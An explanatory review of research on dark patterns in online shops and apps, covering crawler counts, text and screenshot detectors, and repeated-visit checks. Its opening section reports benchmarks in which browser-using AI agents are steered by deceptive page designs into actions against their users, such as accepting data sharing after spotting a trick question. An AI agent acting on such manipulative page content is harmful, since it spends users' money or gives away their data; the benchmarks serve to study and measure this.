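Some people now shop online and fill in forms using AI agents, which are language models that operate a browser by clicking and typing. Two benchmarks test whether dark patterns also work on these agents, and their results conflict.

Guo and colleagues gave five agents the *SusBench* tasks. The agents avoided the dark pattern in 62.4% to 68.3% of cases, almost exactly the human rate. Agents and people had trouble with the same designs, namely hidden information, preselection and trick wording. The overall difference wasn't statistically significant, but 29 people are too few to show that the rates are equal.

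The results differed between agents that saw only screenshots and agents that also received the page's code. The two screenshot agents avoided 65.5% of pop-up advertisements. The other three avoided at least 93%, using code that identified even a faint close button. The screenshot agents were better at avoiding advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, with a rate of 83.9% compared with 45% to 69% for the other three. The software that processed the page for those three sometimes extracted the fake button but not the small "Advertisement" label above it.

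*DECEPTICON* reports much worse results for agents. It has 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real pages, all of which an agent can complete without triggering the dark pattern. In one task, the agent has to buy a bouquet for under $30 from a site that preselects premium shipping. On the generated sites, six agents triggered the dark pattern in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts, compared with 31.0% for 200 people recruited online. The agents completed nearly every task when the dark patterns were removed, so the sites weren't too hard for them.

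| Category | Agents that triggered it (lowest to highest) | People who triggered it |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | 85.7–100% | 44.0% |
| Social proof | 60.0–94.1% | 17.7% |
| Sneaking | 50.0–86.2% | 54.5% |
| Urgency | 50.0–87.5% | 22.7% |
| Forced action | 45.5–72.2% | 33.8% |
| Misdirection | 47.4–65.6% | 23.3% |

People fell for about a third of the dark patterns in both benchmarks. The results for agents differ more, partly because the benchmarks used different agents. The gap is much smaller for Anthropic's and OpenAI's own computer-use agents, which *DECEPTICON* also tested on 60 tasks. They triggered the dark pattern in 46.6% and 41.7% of those tasks, respectively, compared with 37.6% and 36.3% in *SusBench*.

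The tasks differ too, most obviously for social proof. In Guo and colleagues' example, a message about other customers promotes a free trial unrelated to the agent's task. *DECEPTICON* includes tasks such as buying the best air fryer, for which reviews and popularity are relevant evidence. An agent that relies on a fake review there has been fooled, but it is still pursuing its task.

*DECEPTICON* concludes that more capable models are more susceptible to dark patterns, based mainly on four Qwen models of different sizes. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), triggered 43.8% of the dark patterns according to the paper's appendix, or 38.5% according to its main text. The largest, with 72 billion, triggered 73.7%. But the smallest model completed only 11.7% of its tasks, compared with 38.6% for the largest. Some of its apparent resistance is probably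 incompetence, because a model that fails early in a task never reaches a dark pattern that appears later. Counting only the attempts in which the agent reached the dark pattern would be a fairer test. The trend also disappears among the stronger models, where GPT-5 triggered fewer dark patterns (70.8%) than the older GPT-4o (78.5%).

The effect of more reasoning also varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash triggered 38.5% of the dark patterns when it could use 256 tokens (short pieces of text) for reasoning, and 71.2% when it could use 16,384. In the air fryer task, it closed a pop-up for one air fryer under both limits. Its reasoning under the lower limit discounted the pop-up as marketing, but under the higher limit it later cited the pop-up as a possible sign of quality, and the model bought the product. The rate for OpenAI's o3 hardly changed, from 67.2% at low reasoning effort to 70.2% at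 high. All the models in both benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

Warnings only partly protected the agents. Adding definitions and examples of dark patterns to their instructions reduced the average rate at which four agents fell for the patterns from about 75% to 63%. Telling the agent which category of dark pattern was on the site, as a perfect detector might, reduced it to 46%. An agent could also recognise a trick and still fall for it. One site asked whether the user opposed "not allowing" it to pass personal data to other companies. An agent correctly identified a deceptive double negative, worked through the logic, and chose "yes", which allowed the sharing.

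## Crawling shopping websites and sorting their text

Experiments can measure how a dark pattern affects users, but not how many websites use one. Mathur and colleagues produced the first large count by building a crawler, a program that visits many websites automatically, to collect text from shopping sites. Their software grouped similar pieces of text, and the researchers decided which were dark patterns. Later teams used those decisions to train programs that label text without a person reading it first.

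### Reaching the checkout

The team started with 361,102 popular websites listed by Alexa, a company that ranked sites by traffic. A commercial classification service picked out 46,569 shops, and language-detection software narrowed these to 19,455 in English.

The crawler then had to find product pages. The researchers labelled 714 web addresses by hand as product pages or other pages, and trained a simple statistical model on features such as the length of the address and whether it contained the word "product". The model was 83% accurate. On each page, the crawler followed the link the model rated most likely to lead to a product, and it accepted a page only if it found an "Add to cart" or similar button. It left a site after 100 addresses or 15 minutes, and kept no more than five products from each. This produced 53,180 product pages from 11,286 shops.

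A second crawler imitated a customer. It chose a size or colour, put the product in the basket, opened the basket and clicked through to checkout. Along the way it saved the page code, a screenshot each time the page changed, and a record of the data exchanged between the page and outside servers. In a test on 100 product pages, it reached checkout on 66. On another 14 it put the product in the basket but got no further, usually because the product needed complicated choices, such as the dimensions of a rug. On the remaining 20 the software crashed or couldn't find the right buttons.

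### From 13 million pieces of text to 1,818 dark patterns

The crawler split every page into segments, which are small blocks of visible text such as a button label or a line about delivery. It also captured text that appeared after the page loaded, including pop-ups. In total, it collected about 13 million segments.

Many of the text segments were duplicates, since thousands of pages have an "Add to cart" button. The team replaced every number with a placeholder, so that "Only 2 left" and "Only 7 left" became the same text, and kept one copy of each distinct segment, which left about 1.3 million.

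To group the segments, the team converted each one into a list of word counts, known as a "bag of words" because it ignores word order. They left out common words such as "the" and any word that appeared in fewer than 100 segments, which left a vocabulary of 10,133 words. A standard statistical technique compressed the counts into three numbers per segment while keeping over 95% of the variation. A clustering algorithm then grouped segments with similar numbers into 10,277 clusters of at least ten segments each, and set aside those that didn't fit any cluster. This process could easily miss a trick with unusual wording, because its most distinctive words might not be in the vocabulary.

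The clusters only made the text quicker to read. One researcher looked through all 10,277 and kept 1,768 that might contain dark patterns, such as stock notices. The team then examined the screenshots and visited the live websites to see each message in context. The team's kappa of 0.74 measures agreement only in this second stage. Only one person reviewed the 8,509 clusters discarded in the first stage, so the number of dark patterns missed there is unknown.

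The researchers found 1,818 instances of dark patterns on 1,254 shops, or 11.1% of those they crawled. They sorted the instances into 15 types in seven categories.

| Category | Instances | Shops | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | 679 | 609 | Low-stock message (632) |
| Urgency | 481 | 437 | Countdown timer (393) |
| Social proof | 325 | 275 | Activity message (313) |
| Misdirection | 270 | 244 | Confirmshaming (169) |
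| Obstruction | 31 | 31 | Hard to cancel (31) |
| Sneaking | 26 | 23 | Hidden subscription (14) |
| Forced action | 6 | 6 | Forced enrolment (6) |

Low-stock messages, countdown timers and activity messages ("35 people added this item to cart") make up almost three quarters of the instances. All three use short, standard phrases on product pages, which this method is best at finding. The team found only seven cases of "sneak into basket" and five of hidden costs.

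More popular shops were more likely to use dark patterns. The correlation with Alexa rank was −0.62, negative because the most visited site has rank 1. This figure appears to be based on groups of similarly ranked shops. Popularity is therefore much less strongly related to whether an individual shop uses dark patterns.

### Is 11% a lower bound?

Mathur and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, mainly because they analysed only text and only some of each shop's pages. Text analysis can miss a pale "decline" button next to a bright "accept" button, because the wording is ordinary. The team recorded 25 cases of visual interference only because they noticed them while checking text. The crawler also skipped home pages, search results and account creation, and it never bought anything, so it couldn't reach offers that appear after a purchase.

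The checkout failures matter most for hidden costs. The crawler failed to reach checkout for about a third of the test products. The paper also describes it clicking through to checkout but not filling in the forms there, which often come before the extra charges. The count of five shops is therefore a poor estimate of how many add fees late in checkout. The crawl was also restricted to English, so the 11.1% figure can't be applied to shops in other languages.

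The definition of a dark pattern also affects whether the figure is a lower bound, because the team counted true low-stock messages and countdown timers as well as false ones. The researchers confirmed deception in 234 of the 1,818 instances, partly by revisiting sites to see whether timers restarted. These 234 instances appeared on 183 shops, or 1.6% of those crawled. That percentage is also a minimum, because the researchers could not check many of the other messages.

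### Companies that supply dark patterns

Many of the shops got their activity messages from outside suppliers. When a pop-up showed a recent purchase by "Jane from Washington, DC", the team searched the saved network traffic for "Jane" and "Washington, DC" to find the server that had sent the names. Where this failed, they inspected the live site by hand. They identified 22 suppliers, then searched every shop's traffic for those suppliers' servers and found matches for 1,066 shops.

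That number is much larger than the 264 shops where the team recorded activity messages. A shop might use a supplier for something else, or display the messages on pages the crawler didn't visit. Twelve of the 22 suppliers also advertised tools for urgency, scarcity or pressured selling.

Some suppliers were open about deception. One, Boost, had a web page about creating fake orders titled "Fake it till you make it". The most widespread supplier, Beeketing, was on 406 shops. Its Sales Pop plug-in let shopkeepers enter invented sales, and Shopify, a company that provides software for online shops, temporarily removed it from its app store. Deceptive Patterns' *Social proof*, a book chapter on Brignull's site, explains that such apps get into the store because shops can also use them honestly. A supplier's code on a page is therefore a reason to investigate the shop but doesn't prove that its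 messages are false.

Rossi and Parkin (2026) call this business "dark-patterns-as-a-service" in *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, an interview study of people who work in and around regulation. Regulators can target suppliers efficiently, since changing one supplier's product could change hundreds of shops at once.

### Training programs to label text

Repeating the 2019 crawl would mean reading thousands of clusters again. A supervised text classifier avoids most of this work by learning from examples that people have already labelled.

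The first attempts at automation were much cruder. *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (Yada, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 framework by Andrea Curley and colleagues whose automated part searched for keywords such as "opt-in" and "opt-out". A rule like this flags legitimate opt-outs and misses any trick that uses other words. In 2022, Soe and colleagues trained a model on cookie notices from 300 news sites, using ten features recorded by hand. Its accuracy ranged from 50% for obstruction to 72% for nagging.

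Yada and colleagues built a dataset that needed no hand-recorded features. They took the dark pattern texts from the 2019 crawl and removed blanks and duplicates, which left 1,178. They added 1,178 ordinary texts from shopping websites. To test a classifier, they divided the data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set.

Four older methods that used only word counts were 95.4% to 96.2% accurate. RoBERTa, a language model pre-trained on a large body of text, did best, with 97.5% accuracy after the team fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on the shopping examples. It classified about 30 more of the 2,356 texts correctly than the best word-counting method did. Another large language model, XLNet, was 94.2% accurate, worse than all four older methods.

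Simple methods did so well because the task was easy. The paper's examples of dark patterns include "In Stock only 3 left", while its examples of ordinary text include "International Shipping Policy" and "Clothes, Shoes & Accessories". A program can tell most of these apart by recognising sales talk. The researchers also don't mention merging texts that differ only in a number, so near-copies of the same message may have been in both the training and test sets.

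Dark patterns make up half of the dataset but are rare on real pages. RoBERTa's precision of 0.984 and recall of 0.967 imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the ordinary texts. If it made errors at the same rate on the 1.3 million segments from the 2019 crawl, it would find about 1,100 of the 1,178 known dark pattern texts and raise around 20,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 20 would be correct. That would still save a researcher a lot of reading, but nobody could use the raw output to estimate how common dark patterns are.

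Later scores are similar. *Detecting Deceptive Dark Patterns in E-commerce Platforms* (2024) reports 96% accuracy for BERT, a language model closely related to RoBERTa, at sorting text into seven categories of dark pattern or "not dark pattern". *Detecting dark patterns in shopping websites* (2025) reports 97% for BERT and 95.4% and 95.8% for two older methods, so the language model's advantage is small, as it was in 2022.

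Datasets limit detection more than models do. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns*, examined four datasets containing 5,561 instances, some of them images, and found examples of only 30 of the 68 types in their taxonomy. Koçyiğit (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Mitigating Deceptive Design*, found that existing datasets also contain unreliable labels, including a mistaken example of a "countdown timer". Koçyiğit built a new benchmark labelled by experts and separately used language models to write additional dark pattern texts. Training on these texts improved the classifiers, but generated examples can't reveal dark patterns that nobody has noticed yet.

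### A harder test: terms and conditions

Tsai, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Terms and Where to Find Them*, used crawling, clustering and classification to study the terms and conditions of online shops. One shop offered a "free" fitness watch for the price of shipping, but its terms enrolled buyers in an $86-a-month app subscription that the payment page didn't mention. The team regards such terms as closely related to dark patterns, although the terms aren't part of the interface.

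The test set had 245 terms, 126 of them unfavourable to the customer and 119 harmless. Three researchers had labelled them independently and then resolved their disagreements. This is a harder test than separating stock notices from menu headings, because both groups consist of contract language. The team tried OpenAI's GPT-4o in three ways:

| Version of GPT-4o | Unfavourable terms found (recall) | Harmless terms wrongly flagged | F1 |
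|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the task | 72.6% | 58.6% | 61.4% |
| Description of each type of term | 96.6% | 34.4% | 82.5% |
| The same, after fine-tuning on 244 labelled terms | 92.1% | 2.3% | 94.6% |

Describing the types of unfavourable terms helped the model find more of them, but it still flagged a third of the harmless terms. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated these false alarms, though the model then missed a few more unfavourable terms. A good taxonomy and a few hundred carefully labelled examples made more difference here than the choice between BERT and word counts did for shopping messages.

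The team then ran the fine-tuned model on about 1.9 million terms from 8,979 shops, and it flagged 10,150. In the test, it had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless terms, a rate that would have produced over 40,000 false alarms in the crawl. The rate in the crawl must therefore have been lower, perhaps because most real terms are easier to dismiss. The team doesn't report the model's precision on the crawled terms.

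Tsai and colleagues found at least one unfavourable financial term on 42% of the 8,251 shops from a list of popular websites. This isn't comparable with the 11.1% from 2019, because Tsai and colleagues' taxonomy includes common policies such as making customers pay for return shipping. The terms were more frequent on less popular sites, whereas Mathur and colleagues found dark patterns more often on popular ones.

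### The same words on two websites

Text classifiers can't detect anything that depends on colour or layout. Nayak, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Detecting Online Deceptive Patterns*, make this criticism of earlier work and use screenshots instead. But text classifiers also have a problem with messages that consist entirely of words. Suppose two florists display the same sentence:

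- The first florist's page has "Only 2 bouquets left for delivery today", and there are two bouquets in the cold room.
- The second florist's page has "Only 2 bouquets left for delivery today", and a script displays the number 2 to every visitor.

A classifier that receives only the sentence must give both pages the same label. If only false claims count as dark patterns, one of those labels will be wrong, and a larger model or more training data wouldn't fix the error.

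Adding more measurements of the text doesn't help either. *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026) describes a detector that includes a BERT classifier trained on 12,000 phrases. The detector flags a block of text if the estimated probability of deceptive language is at least 0.75 and the text also has either a strongly negative tone or at least two time-pressure words per 20 words. All three measurements would be the same for the two florists.

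A classifier trained on the 2019 data would probably flag both pages, and this wouldn't lower its score on that dataset, because the labels don't depend on whether a message is true. A program with 97% accuracy on such data is good at recognising low-stock messages but can't necessarily tell which shops are lying. An investigator would need the stock records, the page's code or a second visit to tell the two florists apart.

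## Recognising dark patterns from screenshots

A screenshot shows the colours and layout that text classifiers miss, though it wouldn't reveal whether a florist is lying about its stock. Suppose the florist's checkout page has a box labelled "Send me special offers", a large green "Accept all cookies" button and a small grey link for refusing them. From an image, a program can measure each element's size, colour, contrast and position, and check whether the box is already ticked.

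In *Unveiling the Tricks*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) built a screenshot detector called UIGuard, starting by working out which dark patterns a single screen can reveal. One screen can show that a button is more prominent than its alternative, but it isn't enough to identify a hidden cost, because identifying one requires checking whether an earlier page mentioned the charge. Pre-ticked boxes and nagging are only partly visible. A screenshot shows that a box is ticked but not whether the app or the user ticked it, and it shows a pop-up but not how often the pop-up appears. UIGuard flags these cases as warnings. Other early detectors were also limited to patterns visible on one screen, a limit that *From Exploration to Revelation* (2024) tried to overcome.

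### Hand-written rules

UIGuard combines several small image models with rules that the researchers wrote by hand. One of the paper's examples is a full-screen advertisement in an Android app, with a "Close" button and an "Install" button. UIGuard would process it in six steps:

1. An object detection model draws a box around each element and names its type, such as "button" or "checkbox".
2. Text recognition software reads the words, and UIGuard matches them to the boxes.
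3. Two image classifiers identify icons and check whether any checkbox is ticked. A separate search looks for the small symbols that advertising networks put on their advertisements.
4. UIGuard takes the most common colour in each button as its background, and the colour most different from that as its text.
5. A clustering algorithm groups elements with similar types, sizes, positions and text, which should put the two buttons together.
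6. The rules are applied to the results. The advertising symbol and its position suggest a pop-up advertisement. If the grouped buttons differ greatly in colour and one contains a word such as "close" or "skip", UIGuard reports a "false hierarchy", where one option is more prominent than an equal alternative.

To test UIGuard, two researchers labelled 6,352 screens from 1,023 apps. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.97 on whether a screen had a dark pattern and 0.89 on which type it was. UIGuard flagged 82% of the 1,353 screens with dark patterns and only 3.8% of the 4,999 without any. For the 1,660 individual dark patterns, its precision was 0.82 and its recall was 0.77.

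Those averages depend heavily on one pattern that is easy to detect. Tiny close buttons, mostly on advertisements, made up 41% of the cases, and UIGuard found 94% of them. Excluding this pattern, the paper's counts give a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.65. UIGuard also has a perfect score for free trials that turn into paid subscriptions, but the test set had only one example.

*AidUI* (Mansur, Salma and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar approach to apps and websites. Its detector looks for six kinds of icon, such as rating stars, and for set phrases such as "only [number] in stock". A piece of the screen gets points towards a dark pattern if its text matches a phrase, if a neighbour's text does, if it is much brighter or darker than its neighbours, and if it differs from them in size. These points make up 80% of the final score, and icons make up the rest where they are relevant.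 The brightness test works in greyscale, so it could easily miss the difference between a yellow button and a white one.

The two teams used different test sets, but some of their categories are roughly equivalent:

| Dark pattern | UIGuard cases | Precision | Recall | AidUI cases | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked option | 146 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 111 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| One option more prominent | 273 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
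| Disguised advertisement | 46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 21 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Nagging | 188 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 57 | 0.52 | 0.77 |

Judging prominence is one of the best reasons to use images, yet both detectors missed more than half of the cases that depend on it. Most of their alarms for disguised advertisements were wrong. Chen and colleagues partly blame the definition, because people disagree about how closely an advertisement has to resemble its surroundings. UIGuard also made simpler mistakes, such as labelling the words "Rate the app!" in a settings menu as nagging, although nothing had popped up. AidUI raised false alarms on 36 of 243 harmless screens (15%), mostly for default settings.

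Both teams also tested their systems with text alone. AidUI's F1 fell from 0.60 to 0.27 on apps, but only from 0.79 to 0.70 on websites, where most of the test cases were messages about stock, time or other shoppers. Comparing the sizes of elements made much more difference than comparing their brightness. UIGuard's average F1 across all patterns was 0.49 with text alone and 0.82 with every component, and most of that improvement came from searching for advertising symbols.

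### Training a detector on labelled screens

Hand-written rules need constant maintenance. One alternative is to train an object detector on labelled examples. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Building UI/UX Dataset for Dark Pattern Detection*, collected 4,066 screenshots from 194 platforms, most of them widely used in South Korea. They trained YOLOv12x, a model that locates and classifies objects in an image in a single pass. It processes about 40 images a second, fast enough to run while someone browses.

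The model's headline score of 92.8% measures how well it finds parts of an interface, not how well it detects dark patterns. The researchers labelled buttons, checkboxes, input fields, pop-ups and QR codes, but didn't record whether a button was misleading. A box drawn around the florist's "Accept all cookies" button counts as correct, and so does one around an ordinary button on a tax office's website, which the dataset also includes.

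The score is "mean average precision", which summarises precision at different levels of recall and averages the result over the five kinds of element. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the one a person drew is at least half of the total area the two cover. Jang and colleagues have built a good replacement for UIGuard's first step. That step needs improvement, since UIGuard's element detection had an F1 of only 0.58, though on a harder task with 15 types of element. They interpret their result as finding "dark pattern UI elements" more than nine times out of ten, which is less accurate because a detector built on YOLOv12x would still need rules or another model to decide which buttons are dark patterns.

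### DPGuard and multimodal models

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text. Researchers can give it a screenshot and a set of definitions and ask which dark patterns are present, without writing a rule for every phrase. In *50 Shades of Deceptive Patterns*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o this way to build a detector called DPGuard.

One dataset combines earlier ones, including those for UIGuard and AidUI, with 1,666 new screenshots. It has 6,725 images and, according to the paper's abstract, 10,421 instances of dark patterns. That figure includes 3,377 harmless screens, each counted as one instance of "no dark pattern", so the dataset has 7,044 instances of actual dark patterns.

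DPGuard works in two stages. First, an image classifier, ResNet101, decides whether a screen contains any dark pattern. To save money, only the screens it flags are sent to GPT-4o, which names the patterns. The team trained the classifier on part of the dataset, and on screens it hadn't seen in training, it had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.88.

GPT-4o did much worse at the first task, with a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.80, but much of the gap may have nothing to do with ability, because the two models were apparently tested on different mixes of screens. Half the screens in the classifier's test set had dark patterns. GPT-4o flagged about 25% of harmless screens, so with the same recall, its precision on a similar mix would be about 0.76. Its actual precision of 0.38 implies that only about 16% of the screens in its test set had dark patterns.

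For the second stage, the team had GPT-4o improve its own instructions. They started with a plain request to detect deceptive patterns and a set of definitions. In each round, GPT-4o paraphrased the request, added a check (for example, of colours) or removed one. The team discarded versions that strayed too far from the original meaning, tested the others on 100 screens and kept the best.

After 25 rounds, the F1 score for naming patterns had risen from 0.50 to 0.53 when all cases were pooled (the "micro" average) and from 0.35 to 0.41 when every category counted equally (the "macro" average). Prompt wording therefore matters, especially for rare patterns, but about half of GPT-4o's labels were still wrong.

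Shi and colleagues then compared the complete system with the two older detectors. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Dark pattern | UIGuard, apps | AidUI, apps | DPGuard, apps | AidUI, websites | DPGuard, websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised advertisement | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| False hierarchy | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Pre-ticked option | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
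| Nagging | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Small close button | 0.94 | Not covered | 0.49 | Not covered | 0.26 |
| Hidden costs | Not covered | Not covered | 0.27 | Not covered | 0.25 |
| Micro average | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Macro average | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.35 |

DPGuard has the best average precision (0.63) and recall (0.69). It is clearly better at judging prominence, which the older systems failed at. But its lead is smaller than it looks in the table, for several reasons.

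The macro average gives a detector zero for any pattern it doesn't cover. For the 12 dark patterns that UIGuard covers, the average F1 on apps is 0.51 for DPGuard and 0.46 for UIGuard, a much smaller difference. The biggest improvement is for disguised advertisements, but Shi and colleagues had extended that category to banners at the top and bottom of the screen, which UIGuard's developers had not included.

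The micro averages include harmless screens, which are the largest category for apps. DPGuard's F1 on these is 0.98, well above the 0.88 that its classifier achieved on unseen screens. The comparison used as many harmless screens as the whole dataset contains, so it apparently included screens that the classifier had trained on. But more than half of the dark pattern screens from apps came from UIGuard's original test set, which may have favoured UIGuard.

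The dataset had only seven examples of "sneak into basket" and ten trick questions, so the team left both categories out of the evaluation. DPGuard found none of the seven app designs that made prices hard to compare.

### Running DPGuard on 2,000 apps and websites

The team next ran DPGuard on screens from 1,000 Android apps and 1,000 websites. They chose the websites from a popularity ranking but picked the apps at random, so the paper's description of all 2,000 as popular is wrong. After removing failures and near-duplicates, they were left with 2,905 screens from 770 apps and 9,396 from 765 websites.

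DPGuard reported at least one dark pattern on 49.0% of the websites and 25.7% of the apps. The app figure is 246 out of 958, but only 770 apps had any screens in the final set. Dividing by 770 instead would raise the share to 32%.

Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how common dark patterns are. The team checked a sample of the results by hand but doesn't report how many were correct. In the earlier test, DPGuard's classifier flagged 88% of screens with dark patterns and 13% of harmless ones. If it performed equally well here, and GPT-4o didn't clear any of the flagged screens, nearly half of the flagged app screens would be false alarms. For websites the share would be about 15%, because DPGuard flagged a much larger fraction of their screens.

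The results also can't show that dark patterns have become more common since Mathur and colleagues found them on 11.1% of shops, because Shi and colleagues looked at different kinds of website and used broader definitions. For example, their "hidden information" category includes putting terms of service behind a link, which is normal on the web. Hidden information was among the three most common categories on websites, along with false hierarchy and forced enrolment.

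### Giving reasons for a verdict

DPGuard outputs a list of labels. *DeceptiLens* (Kocyigit, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector of the same name, designed to justify its decisions as well. It prompts GPT-4o with a screenshot to check for one kind of dark pattern at a time, such as "bad defaults". The system first retrieves a relevant passage from the 2024 ontology or from *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* and adds it to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. GPT-4o then has to describe the measurable features of the screen, assess them step by step, and give a conclusion with a reference.

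For example, given a settings page with every switch already on, DeceptiLens noted the switches, explained that users would have to act to protect their privacy, and quoted a definition of bad defaults.

The ground truth came from 14 researchers who had published on dark patterns. Three of them judged each screenshot, and they agreed unanimously on only 72% of the images, with a kappa of 0.57. The paper's percentages imply 74 screenshots, with these results:

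| | Experts unanimous | Experts split two to one |
|---|---|---|
| DeceptiLens and experts both say yes | 38 | 11 |
| DeceptiLens says yes, experts say no | 6 | 7 |
| DeceptiLens says no, experts say yes | 0 | 2 |
| Both say no | 9 | 1 |

DeceptiLens flagged 62 of the 74 screens, including 13 of the 23 that most experts considered harmless. Kocyigit and colleagues emphasise that it missed none of the dark patterns that all three experts recognised, but a program that flagged every screen would also have perfect recall. Where the experts were divided, DeceptiLens agreed with the majority no more often than chance would predict.

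The paper reports an overall accuracy of 90.5%, which can't be right because it is higher than the accuracy on both the unanimous cases (88.7%) and the others (57.1%). The counts above give an overall accuracy of 80%, compared with 69% for always answering "yes".

The experts rated the explanations more highly. Each scored five of them from 1 to 5, and the median was 5 for clarity and correctness and 4 for completeness and verifiability. The lowest scores were 3, for correctness on hidden costs and items added to the basket, and for verifiability on countdown timers and limited-time messages. These patterns often need evidence from more than one screen. With so few ratings, though, the differences between categories may be due to chance.

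In comments and interviews, the experts described more specific problems. One explanation relied on a box being pre-ticked when it wasn't. Others used phrases such as "may make users feel", which one expert said were so cautious that they might always be true. Some assumed that a claim on the page was false, but one participant said that "the AI cannot know if the claim is false or truthful".

A fluent explanation can make errors like these harder to catch. Several experts trusted an explanation more because it cited a paper they knew, even though checking the citation would have taken a lot of work. The ratings measure whether specialists found the reasoning convincing, not whether it would help an ordinary user or an official spot a wrong verdict. Kocyigit and colleagues suggest asking users for their own judgement before showing them the model's.

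GPT-4o may also have encountered some of the test screenshots, or descriptions of them, in training. Kocyigit and colleagues took theirs from published research and websites, often with the dark pattern already identified, and many of DPGuard's came from public datasets. Neither paper reports a test for this prior exposure. In one case, DeceptiLens found "hidden costs" in a screenshot that a 2019 paper had presented as an example of that pattern, while the experts said it wasn't a dark pattern. The model might have produced this answer independently or learned it from the published example, so new screenshots would be a better test.

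### More recent models

DPGuard and DeceptiLens both use GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. *DECEPTICON* tested how well several models, none newer than 2025, identified dark patterns from screenshots and text while an agent worked through a task. Every model identified at least one dark pattern in 63% or more of the tasks. At individual steps, the models were right only 32% to 71% of the time, and they had particular trouble with patterns that weren't visually obvious.

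Work from 2026 has concentrated on better definitions and new training methods. In *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026), a model checks a browsing agent's screenshots using definitions that five specialists helped to refine, whereas DPGuard's definitions came from a taxonomy alone. The specialists labelled examples with an average agreement (kappa) of 0.85. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts a training method that rewards answers a program can check, which reduces the need for human labels.

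Better models should make fewer mistakes about colour, layout and wording, but they can't recover information that isn't in the image. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) found that an agent reliably detected immediately visible patterns but had an F1 of only 54.8% for hidden information, even though it could move between pages.

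## Checking urgency and scarcity claims through repeated visits

A second visit to a page can often show whether a countdown is genuine, which a screenshot can't. "Offer ends in 10 minutes" means the offer will be gone in 11, and "Only 2 left" means the shop will run out after two more sales unless it restocks. Both are factual claims, so an investigator can compare them with what happens next.

Tools that rely on appearance can't make this comparison. Shi and colleagues put countdown timers, low-stock messages and confirmshaming into one class, "toying with emotion". One warning in *DECEPTICON* told shopping agents to pick a different item if they saw a countdown timer, so an agent that followed it would also avoid genuine sales.

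### A visit every four hours

Mathur and colleagues had their crawler revisit shops whose messages changed. It visited each shop every four hours for five days, or about 30 times. They then tested each kind of claim differently.

To check countdown timers, the researchers joined the screenshots from successive visits into videos and watched them. They called a timer deceptive if the same offer remained after it ran out, whether or not the timer restarted. On justfab.com, for example, a discount was still available after its 60-minute countdown ended.

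The researchers ignored low-stock messages where the number never changed and worked out by hand how the other shops produced theirs. Sixteen shops lowered the number on a fixed schedule, regardless of actual sales. Another, forwardrevive.com, picked a random number each time the page loaded. Eight of these 17 shops used scripts from outside suppliers. The researchers checked messages about other shoppers' activity by reading the page code.

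| Claim | Found | Deceptive | Share | Shops with deceptive claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown timer | 393 | 157 | 40% | 140 |
| Activity message | 313 | 29 | 9% | 20 |
| Low-stock message | 632 | 17 | 3% | 17 |

These shares don't show that shops lie more about time than about stock, because visitors can check whether an offer outlasts its deadline but can't check a shop's inventory. The study also ignored stock numbers that never changed, which excluded the crudest lie, a permanent "Only 2 left". Another 49 low-stock messages gave no number to track, and five days is too short to test a timer with a week left to run.

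Repeated visits can also expose false claims about the past. When a product was out of stock, 6pm.com showed shoppers a pop-up reading "You just missed it", even if the product had been out of stock on previous days.

### Random numbers in the page code

Anyone can read a page's code, because a browser has to download it to display the page. On most of the 20 shops with deceptive activity messages, the code generated a random number and inserted it into a sentence about how many people were "currently viewing" the product. Other shops had written old notifications into the page, where they never changed. Thredup.com combined invented names and places with a fixed list of products that it always described as just sold.

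Code like this is better evidence than a number that changes between visits, because the number of real viewers also rises and falls. But researchers can see the code only if the number is made up in the browser. If the shop's server makes it up and sends the finished sentence, the page looks the same as an honest shop's. For this reason, Mathur and colleagues left out all messages that came from a server. A dishonest shop could therefore avoid detection by moving a few lines of code to its server.

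### Badges that never go away

Bansal, Banerjee and Chakraborty (2022), in *These Deals Won't Last!*, checked shops less often but for much longer. They tracked badges, small labels such as "Few Left" or "Deal of the Day" beside products in search results. Their software ran the same searches on 12 Indian shopping sites every 12 hours for 45 days in the summer of 2021 and saved up to 100 results from each search. The 90 snapshots covered 62,889 products, 43% of which had a badge at least once.

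The study used two measures:

- occurrence = snapshots in which the product has the badge / all snapshots
- consistency = longest unbroken run of snapshots with the badge / all snapshots

A product with a badge in the first 30 and last 30 of 90 snapshots has an occurrence of 60/90, or 0.67, but a consistency of 30/90, or 0.33.

Only 9.4% of the products that received a badge kept it for more than half of the snapshots. The figure for urgency badges was 15.4%, which surprised the researchers because they had expected these to disappear quickly. On three of the sites, 46 products had a scarcity badge in all 90 snapshots, and three moisturisers on Amazon's Indian site had an urgency badge throughout.

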